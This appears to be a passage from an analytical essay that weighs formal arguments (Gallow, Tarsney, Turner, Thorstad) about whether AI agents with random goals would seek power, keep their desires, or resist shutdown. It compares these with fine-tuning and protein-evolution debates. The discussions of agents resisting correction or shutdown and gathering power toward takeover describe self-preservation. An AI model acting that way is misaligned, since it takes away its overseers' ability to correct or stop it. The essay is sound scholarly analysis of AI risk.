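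He also proves that when Sia has n acts to choose from, each has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1) of being the best choice. That minimum is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four, but only about one in a million for 21. No act can have more than a 50% chance, because the best choice must be better than every alternative, and each act has only an even chance of being better than any given one.

The minimum applies when the description of each world includes which act Sia chose. Gallow thinks real decisions are like this. For example, if Sia wants to calculate the digits of π, she may dislike taking time off to turn humanity into computer parts, even if doing so would get her more digits. Assuming that she cares only about the number of digits would rule out that preference in advance.

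Gallow sees no general link between leaving less to chance and the items on Bostrom's list. Sia might find it hard to predict what she would do after making herself cleverer. A plan to wipe out humanity might be less predictable than the alternatives, because its outcome could depend on how people fought back.

### Choices that lead to more choices

Sia's tendencies are stronger when she makes a series of choices. Gallow imagines a game that offers a different prize each day. Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and she is equally likely to want any of them most, she has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day. The same arithmetic applies to Pac-Man's fruit. On this point, Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues that random goals favour keeping options open.

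A similar calculation favours keeping the same desires. Suppose Sia can either choose between *a* and *b* with her present desires, or change her desires first, after which she will certainly choose *a*. Keeping her desires gives her two worlds to choose from, while changing them gives her one. If the scores of all three worlds come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time.

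But wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan starts with the safe option, and many start with roulette, so if Sia picks a whole plan at the outset, she will probably play roulette.

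It is also unclear whether a world without people would give Sia more choices, because other agents tend to create decisions for her to make. Gallow concludes that these biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. He points out that a bias can raise the probability of an outcome that remains unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

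### Goals that treat similar worlds alike

Gallow's third condition, that the scores of different worlds are independent, is much stronger than it looks. If two worlds differ only in the position of one pebble on the moon, the condition implies that knowing Sia loves the first gives us no evidence about whether she hates the second. But someone who wants paperclips, health or revenge would nearly always feel the same about both worlds.

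Independence has a large effect on the bias towards certainty. Suppose that one act leads to a single world, and two others could each lead to any of a million equally likely worlds. With independent scores, the highs and lows of the million worlds cancel almost completely, and Sia chooses the certain act almost 50% of the time. Now suppose that the worlds an act could lead to resemble one another, so that their scores have a correlation of ρ. For N equally likely worlds, the standard deviation of the act's expected utility becomes

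σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

If ρ is 0.5, this is about 0.71σ for a million worlds, compared with 0.001σ under independence. If the worlds that follow different acts are still unrelated, the certain act's share falls to about 37%, and the other two get about 32% each. Most of the bias came from assuming that Sia's feelings about nearly identical worlds are independent.

The even odds between two acts hold more broadly, because the flipping argument also works for correlated scores, as long as every goal is as likely as its opposite.

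### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, does not assume independence. He assumes only that swapping a goal's scores for different outcomes gives an equally likely goal, that no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and that the agent is practically certain to care about something. He then asks when one position gives an agent more power than another, meaning the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probability distributions over outcomes.

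In the simplest case, an agent can gain options without losing any. For example, it might choose between a set of keys to rooms 1 and 2 and a set to rooms 1, 2 and 3. If it is equally likely to want any of the rooms most, it has a one-in-three chance of wanting room 3, and then it takes the larger set. Otherwise it is indifferent and equally likely to take either set. It therefore takes the larger set two thirds of the time. Tarsney proves that if a position improves the agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is, as extra money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it. The agent will even risk a bad outcome to get there, if the risk is small enough.

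Tarsney thinks this partly vindicates Bostrom's list. A living agent can usually choose to do nothing, with roughly the same result as if it were dead, but it also has other options. An agent with new information can always ignore it. Tarsney admits that these examples are idealised, since real choices nearly always close off some possibilities.

They also depend on describing outcomes without the agent's choice. If the description includes what the agent did, as Gallow prefers, then surviving and doing nothing is a different outcome from accepting shutdown, and an agent might hate to resist. Tarsney accepts that such preferences would remove the certainty, but he suspects that random agents might still choose power more often than not, because an aversion to seeking it seems no more likely than a taste for it.

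Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. With ten possible outcomes, suppose an agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. These are the expected utilities for two kinds of agent:

| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
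|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The first agent wants protection from the one outcome it dislikes, and the second wants a better chance of the one outcome it likes. If we know nothing about *which* outcomes an agent prefers, it could be either kind. To predict its choice, we have to know something about the shape of its goals, such as whether there is one outcome it dislikes or one it likes.

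The trade-offs matter less if an agent could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, and coming close to absolute power would be nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks the convergence thesis is more informative about an AI with a good chance of overpowering everyone else than about one with many rivals, for which a bid for power would be risky and take a lot of resources.

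### What depends on the draw

Gallow's results also don't hold for hard-to-please agents. Suppose exactly one of 100 worlds is good for Sia, and each is equally likely to be that world. She can have the first world for certain or a lottery over the other 99. She prefers the lottery 99% of the time, because any chance of the good world is better than none. If instead exactly one world is bad, she prefers the certain world 99% of the time. Gallow's second condition excludes both cases.

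| Result | Draws for which it holds | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Most versions of a goal favour the larger set of outcomes | Any that make all rearrangements of a goal equally likely | Favouring some rearrangements, or dividing up the outcomes differently |
| Neither of two acts is favoured | Any that make each goal as likely as its opposite | Goals that are mostly hard, or mostly easy, to please |
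| Acts that leave less to chance are favoured | Independent scores from the same bell curve | Goals that are mostly hard to please |
| An agent is never worse off with an extra option | All | Options that cost something to have or to consider |

A weighting by simplicity, like the one in Arbital's random draw, doesn't meet the conditions in the first three rows. "As many paperclips as possible" has a short description. If we shuffle its scores among a million worlds, we almost always get a goal with no pattern, which takes a very long description. Turner and colleagues, Gallow and Tarsney all treat the shuffled goal as no less likely than the original, while a simplicity weighting gives it practically no weight. Agents with simple random goals might seek power more or less often than agents with shuffled ones, and none of these theorems shows which.

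### From keeping options open to taking over

An agent can avoid shutdown without trying to rule the world. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales can seek power too.

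The comparison with robbing a bank works only for agents that have scruples, and a randomly drawn goal would be unlikely to include any. The threat from a random agent depends largely on whether it can gain only at our expense. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by asking, which gives each of them complete power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, which would probably be the case with people and a random agent. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that their agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

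Thorstad also objects to treating a goal's rearrangements as things that could easily have happened. For example, he would much rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping the scores he gives these two actions would produce someone who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean he nearly became that person. Blackmailing and murdering her are also options, and counting them increases the number of bad rearrangements without making him more dangerous. He thinks the same applies to a superintelligence with a reasonable ability to learn values.

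As evidence that AIs can learn values, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It said it would not give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence about behaviour, because what models did in the cybersecurity tests differed from what they said.

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) took the theorems to suggest that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, because most goals conflict with ours. He later came to doubt counting arguments. The 2021 paper was more careful, noting that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but that avoiding all the bad versions of it may be hard.

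Designers' efforts can greatly reduce how often an agent resists shutdown. Suppose they want an agent to accept shutdown and succeed nine times out of ten, and that when they fail, they get a random rearrangement of its goal. If shutdown is one of three possible outcomes, the agent resists in two thirds of the failures, or about 7% of all cases. If it is one of 100, the agent resists in 99% of the failures, or just under 10% of all cases. Adding more outcomes can't raise the share above 10%, because the agent resists only when the designers fail.

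## What similar arguments in cosmology and evolution show

Cosmologists and biologists argued about large spaces of possibilities long before AI researchers did. Cosmologists consider the values that the constants of physics might have had, and philosophers still disagree about what follows from them. Biologists consider the possible proteins, and they can explain in some detail how evolution finds ones that work.

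### The claim that the universe is fine-tuned

Physicists have to measure some constants, such as the strength of gravity, because no known theory predicts them. Life seems to need many of these constants to be close to their actual values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* gives the example of the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. If it had been more than about 50% stronger relative to electromagnetism, almost all hydrogen would have burned in the very early universe. If it had been weaker by a similar amount, stars would have made few or no elements heavier than hydrogen.

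A margin of 50% doesn't sound narrow, so the argument depends on the range we compare it with. Robin Collins, a philosopher who thinks God designed the universe, makes such a comparison for gravity in *The Case for Cosmic Design* (2008). If gravity were a billion times stronger, a planet like Earth would crush any animal near our size. But the strong force is 10^40 times as strong as gravity, and a billionfold increase is only about one part in 10^31 of that range.

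According to the fine-tuning argument, if the physical constants took their values by chance, they would almost certainly have ruled out life. Some people conclude that a designer chose the constants. Others propose a multiverse, a vast collection of universes with different constants, most of them lifeless.

Not everyone accepts that the universe is fine-tuned for life. The physicist Fred Adams thinks quite a wide range of universes could support life, and that ours isn't the best one for it. *The Fine-Tuning Argument* (2015) says nobody yet knows whether the physical constants could have been different.

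### Why an endless range causes trouble

McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument*, objected that a narrow range need not have a low probability. Pruss (2003), in *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning*, explained their objection with an imaginary constant K. Its value is 12.4, and life requires it to be between 8.0 and 20.2. If K could be anything up to a million, with every value equally likely, the chance of it allowing life would be about one in 82,000.

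But if K has no upper limit, its values can't all be equally likely, for the same reason that an endless list of minds can't have equal weights. If we instead set a limit and keep raising it, to a billion, then a trillion and so on, the chance that K allows life shrinks towards zero, which seems to help the argument.

But it shrinks towards zero for every other finite range too. Suppose life could exist with K anywhere between a ten-billionth and ten billion. Nobody would be surprised to find K in that range, yet that range's share of an endless range is also zero. By the same argument, this "coarse tuning" would be as good evidence of a designer as fine tuning, so McGrew and colleagues think something is wrong with the argument. In *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005) similarly object that if every finite range has probability zero, the one that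 permits life isn't special.

### Limiting the range

Collins replies that we should compare the life-permitting values only with other values for which physicists can work out whether life could exist. He says researchers do the same when they test vitamins on doctors and nurses because they can keep track of them. The results apply to everyone else as long as there is no reason to think doctors and nurses respond differently.

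Craig (2023) defends this reply in *A Fatal Objection to the Fine-Tuning Argument?* with an example from the philosopher John Leslie. A bullet hits a fly that is alone on a large bare patch of wall. Even if flies cover the rest of the wall, a random shot would be unlikely to hit the only fly in that patch.

One difficulty is that this range depends on how much we know. In *Robin Collins' restricted principle of indifference*, Wallis (2011) imagines physicists learning to assess more and more values without finding any new ones that permit life. By Collins's method, the probability of a life-permitting universe would fall towards zero, even though the universe had not changed.

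Collins has also set the limits at the Planck scale, the energies at which current theories stop working. The physicist Robert Oerter (2013), in *Collins vs. Stenger*, thinks this makes the range far too wide, because physicists expected their theories to fail at energies a trillion times lower. Nobody could predict complex life from the equations of physics even with the actual constants, so we can hardly rule it out for very different ones. Life-permitting values might be scattered through the range, so a small change would prevent life but a larger one might allow it again. Oerter notes that when Collins applied a more modest range to the strong force in earlier work, the result was only about one in ten.

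Barnes (2017), in *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing*, defends the Planck scale as a limit on a constant's possible values. He argues that a constant exists only as part of a theory, so its possible values end where the theory stops making sense. Weighting all values up to that limit equally, he gets a probability of about 10^(−33) for a constant that helps set the masses of particles, and about 10^(−90) for the cosmological constant, which measures the energy of empty space.

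### Weights that aren't equal

Some constants have no units, and their values may have no upper limit. Barnes says we don't have to weight these values equally. Physicists usually expect such constants to be fairly close to 1, and weights that favour values near 1 can add up to 100% even over an infinite range. He also points out that a theory with unknown constants makes no testable predictions unless we can assign probabilities to their values. If we couldn't, ordinary physics would have the same problem as arguments about life.

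Díaz-Pachón, Hössjer and Marks (2021), in *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?*, accept that equal weights fail over an endless range. They replace them with the distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond a few stated facts. For a positive number with a known average μ, the probability of lying between a and b is then

e^(−a/μ) − e^(−b/μ).

Since we don't know the average, choosing the one that makes life most likely gives an upper limit on the probability. For Pruss's constant K, the limit is about 33%. If life instead required K to be between 12.3 and 12.5, the limit would be about 0.6%. A range that is narrow relative to the values in it therefore has a low probability, while a wider range can have a higher one.

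Using this approach, Díaz-Pachón and colleagues found that a ratio of the strength of gravity to the square of the universe's expansion rate was finely tuned in some of the cases they tried, while the size of the small density variations in the early universe was not finely tuned. Their method can therefore tell fine tuning from coarse, but only if one accepts their choice of distributions.

### Accepting coarse tuning

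Pruss keeps the infinite range and accepts that coarse tuning is evidence too. He imagines learning that a bomb will go off somewhere in an infinite universe, with no place more likely than any other. We would have no reason to worry about Earth. We are safer in a larger universe, so it would be strange if we had to start worrying again once the universe became infinite.

Pruss gives up countable additivity so that every finite range can have probability zero. Countable additivity, which de Finetti questioned, is the rule that if an infinite list of outcomes are mutually exclusive, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their individual probabilities.

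Pruss admits that he can't solve another problem, which is that we can write the same law using a different constant. If we use C = e^(−K), which lies between 0 and 1, the life-permitting values fill about 0.03% of that range. If we use C = e^(−(K/14)^10) instead, they fill 99.6% of it. Pruss suspects that we should prefer whichever constant makes the law simplest, but he doesn't find this fully satisfying.

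### Where the debate stands

In *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, Fumagalli (2025) reviews the main objections and concludes that fine-tuning does need explaining. He thinks defenders of this view can limit the range of values considered for the constants, or use infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. He treats the remaining difficulties as open problems in probability theory, because they also arise in parts of cosmology and statistical mechanics that scientists continue to use. According to Fumagalli, even many critics agree that at least some constants were extremely unlikely to permit life.

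Profumo (2026), in *What Naturalness Measures*, is more doubtful about the numbers used to measure fine-tuning. Physicists often measure it by how strongly a result responds to a small change in a constant. Suppose a quantity is proportional to p^4, so that raising p by 1% raises it by about 4%. If we write the theory in terms of q = p² instead, raising q by 1% raises the quantity by only about 2%. The measured sensitivity has halved even though the physics is the same. Profumo argues that only the general form of the relationship is objective. In this example, that form is a power law in both versions.

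An apparent coincidence can also disappear when someone finds the process behind it. The early universe had an extremely even density, which looks improbable if we imagine drawing its starting conditions at random. *Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?* (2025) describes how inflation, a brief period of very rapid expansion, could have smoothed out an uneven start. Astronomers now think the planets formed from a single rotating disc, which explains why their orbits line up. Bernoulli was right that the alignment wasn't due to chance, but he couldn't infer the cause from his calculation.

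### Hoyle's Boeing 747

In 1981, the astronomer Fred Hoyle compared the odds of higher life forms emerging by chance to the odds of a tornado in a junkyard assembling a Boeing 747. He and his colleague Chandra Wickramasinghe had estimated that life needs about 2,000 enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. If each had a one in 10^20 chance of forming at random, the chance of getting all of them would be one in 10^40,000.

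The multiplication is correct, but it assumes the enzymes all had to appear at once from nothing. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this to claiming that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. Mutations are random, but natural selection keeps the useful ones, so later mutations build on earlier ones.

Selection can't explain the first step, since it only works on things that already copy themselves. No one yet knows how the first of these arose. But it could have been much simpler than a modern cell with 2,000 enzymes, so we can't use Hoyle's number to judge how unlikely its origin was.

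### Paths between working proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. There are 20^100, or about 10^130, possible sequences for a chain of 100. In 1969, the biologist Frank Salisbury argued that evolution couldn't find useful proteins among so many sequences. John Maynard Smith, another biologist, answered him in a paper the following year.

Maynard Smith compared evolution to a game in which players turn one word into another by changing a letter at a time, with a real word at every step:

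WORD → WORE → GORE → GONE → GENE

Most of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings are not words, so typing letters at random would rarely produce one. But changing one letter of an existing word gives only 100 possible strings, and several of them are also words.

For proteins, let N be the number of sequences that differ from a working protein by one change, and let f be the fraction of these that work at least as well. Maynard Smith argued that working proteins will form a connected network if

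f × N > 1.

A chain of 100 amino acids has N = 1,900 neighbours, each made by replacing one amino acid with one of the other 19 kinds. So it is enough if slightly more than one neighbour in 1,900 works.

The fraction f applies only to the neighbours of a working protein, so it can be far higher than the fraction of all sequences that work. Gyges cites the proteins in our eyes that detect red and green light, which are about 96% alike. Making either from scratch would be very improbable, but getting from one to the other takes relatively few changes.

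Even when the condition holds, some working proteins may be out of reach, because there could be several networks with no path between them. Critics of evolution can therefore make a better argument than Hoyle's by claiming that a particular path doesn't exist. The biochemist Michael Behe, for example, argued that the flagellum, a tail that bacteria use to swim, could not have evolved in small steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists overwhelmingly reject such claims, and the biologist Kenneth Miller has pointed to strong evidence of how the flagellum evolved.

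### How rare working proteins are

Estimates of the share of protein sequences that work differ enormously. In 2001, Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about six trillion proteins, each with a stretch of 80 random amino acids. They repeatedly selected the ones that bound ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy, and found four unrelated families. After allowing for losses during the experiment, they estimated that about one in 10^11 random sequences would bind ATP as well as these did.

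In 2004, Douglas Axe, who later became a prominent advocate of intelligent design, studied part of an enzyme that protects bacteria by breaking down penicillin and similar antibiotics. Starting from a weak version of the enzyme, he randomly replaced ten amino acids at a time in four places, while keeping the pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling ones. He then tested which versions still worked at a low level.

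Axe estimated from these results that one in 10^64 sequences with the right pattern would form a working version of that part. He then adjusted for how many sequences have a suitable pattern and how many other shapes could do the same job, and got one in 10^77.

The two estimates differ by a factor of 10^66, mainly because they concern different functions. Sticking to a molecule is much easier than breaking one apart, because breaking one apart requires a precise structure. Keefe and Szostak also accepted any protein that stuck to their target molecule, while Axe began with a single enzyme and had to estimate how many alternatives there were. Critics add that Axe's starting enzyme already worked badly and couldn't tolerate many more changes, which made working sequences look rarer.

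Axe's figure also relies on a long extrapolation, in which a modest error at each position compounds over the whole chain. The part he studied has about 150 amino acids, so one in 10^64 corresponds to an average factor of about 0.37 per position. If the average were 0.5 instead, the result would be about one in 10^45.

Neither experiment measured the fraction f in Maynard Smith's condition. Even if Axe's estimate is right, a large share of a working enzyme's neighbours could still work. The estimates matter most for explaining how the first proteins arose, when there were no earlier ones to modify.

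### What carries over from the constants to minds

The list of possible minds is endless, so people who count minds face the same problem as people who count universes. Collins's solution would count only minds whose behaviour we can assess. These are mostly existing AIs and others like them, so we would learn little about superintelligence from the count.

Leslie's fly analogy suggests looking at the effects of small changes, which researchers can test. For example, training GPT-4o on flawed code had broad effects, so at least some small changes matter a great deal. If most small changes turned out to be harmless, it would matter less that distant parts of mind design space are full of terrible minds.

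Barnes has another example that fits AI well. An urn contains one yellow ball and 99 purple ones. The philosopher Hans Halvorson had said that the chance of drawing the yellow ball is 1%, but Barnes replies that the contents of the urn don't settle this, because we also need to know how someone draws the ball. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the person ignores colour, a 25% chance that they want yellow and a 25% chance that they want purple. If they can see into the urn and easily reach any ball, the chance of yellow is

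0.5 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 25.5%.

But if the urn is dark and has a narrow neck, even someone who wants the yellow ball will get it only 1% of the time. AI companies presumably want the yellow ball, so the number of purple ones matters mainly if the companies can't see what they are choosing.

Biology is a more useful comparison for AI than cosmology is, because developers know a great deal about how they train an AI and can change the procedure and run it again. Nobody knows of a process that sets the physical constants, so cosmologists may have to rely on weights that represent their ignorance.

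### Gyges's charge against the argument for AI doom

Gyges argues that the case for AI doom and a creationist argument about proteins both mistake a directed search for a random draw. Creationists say evolution could never find a working protein because so many sequences don't work. Pessimists about AI, as Gyges describes them, say developers will never find an AI that spares humanity because so many possible AIs would kill everyone.

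According to Gyges, the closest thing to a random draw in modern AI is a large untrained neural network, which produces nothing useful. Developers start from existing models and train them on human data, towards goals chosen by people. They also move in fairly small steps, so Gyges thinks things can go badly wrong only if developers greatly misjudge the size of a step or how well they understand the models they already have.

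Gyges finds the same mistake in how people interpret the "no free lunch" theorems of computer science. The theorems imply that no search method beats any other on average over all possible problems. Yet some methods work very well in practice, because real problems aren't a random selection and often resemble one another. Researchers have proved that the theorems don't hold when simpler problems get more weight.

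The charge is fair against anyone who infers a high probability of disaster directly from the size of mind design space. Gyges thinks Yudkowsky and his colleagues have always done this, and cites a 2013 statement that a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing we consider worthwhile. But their argument also relies on the premise that no known method selects for acceptable goals precisely enough, which they support with claims about how training works. A creationist making a similar argument would have to explain why natural selection fails, as Behe tried to do for the flagellum.

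### What selection finds

Axe estimated that sequences able to do the job of the enzyme he studied are extraordinarily rare, yet bacteria have such enzymes and use them to survive antibiotics. Doctors who prescribe penicillin help these enzymes spread, because the drug kills bacteria that lack them. The comparison with evolution therefore suggests that selection can find very rare things, but not that they will be good for people, since these enzymes help bacteria survive treatment that patients need.

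Evolution therefore gives us good reason to reject the claim that acceptable goals are too rare for training to find. Even if only one goal in 10^77 were acceptable, about 256 bits of selection towards acceptable goals would be enough to find one. But evolution doesn't show that training selects for acceptable goals, which is the main point in dispute. Gyges concedes that we can't infer how hard it is to optimise for good values from the use of human data and human-related objectives, because many values that concern humans are bad for them.

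A protein that doesn't work usually harms the organism, so natural selection can act on the failure, whereas a bad goal may not affect an AI's performance in training at all.

Evolution can meet Maynard Smith's condition with a small f because N is large. Most failures don't stop evolution, because they harm only one organism and the original protein survives in others. Developers can also make many versions of a model and discard the bad ones. If one version in 100 were acceptable and they made 1,900, about 19 would be acceptable. But developers would have to identify those 19 before any of the other 1,881 caused an irreversible disaster.
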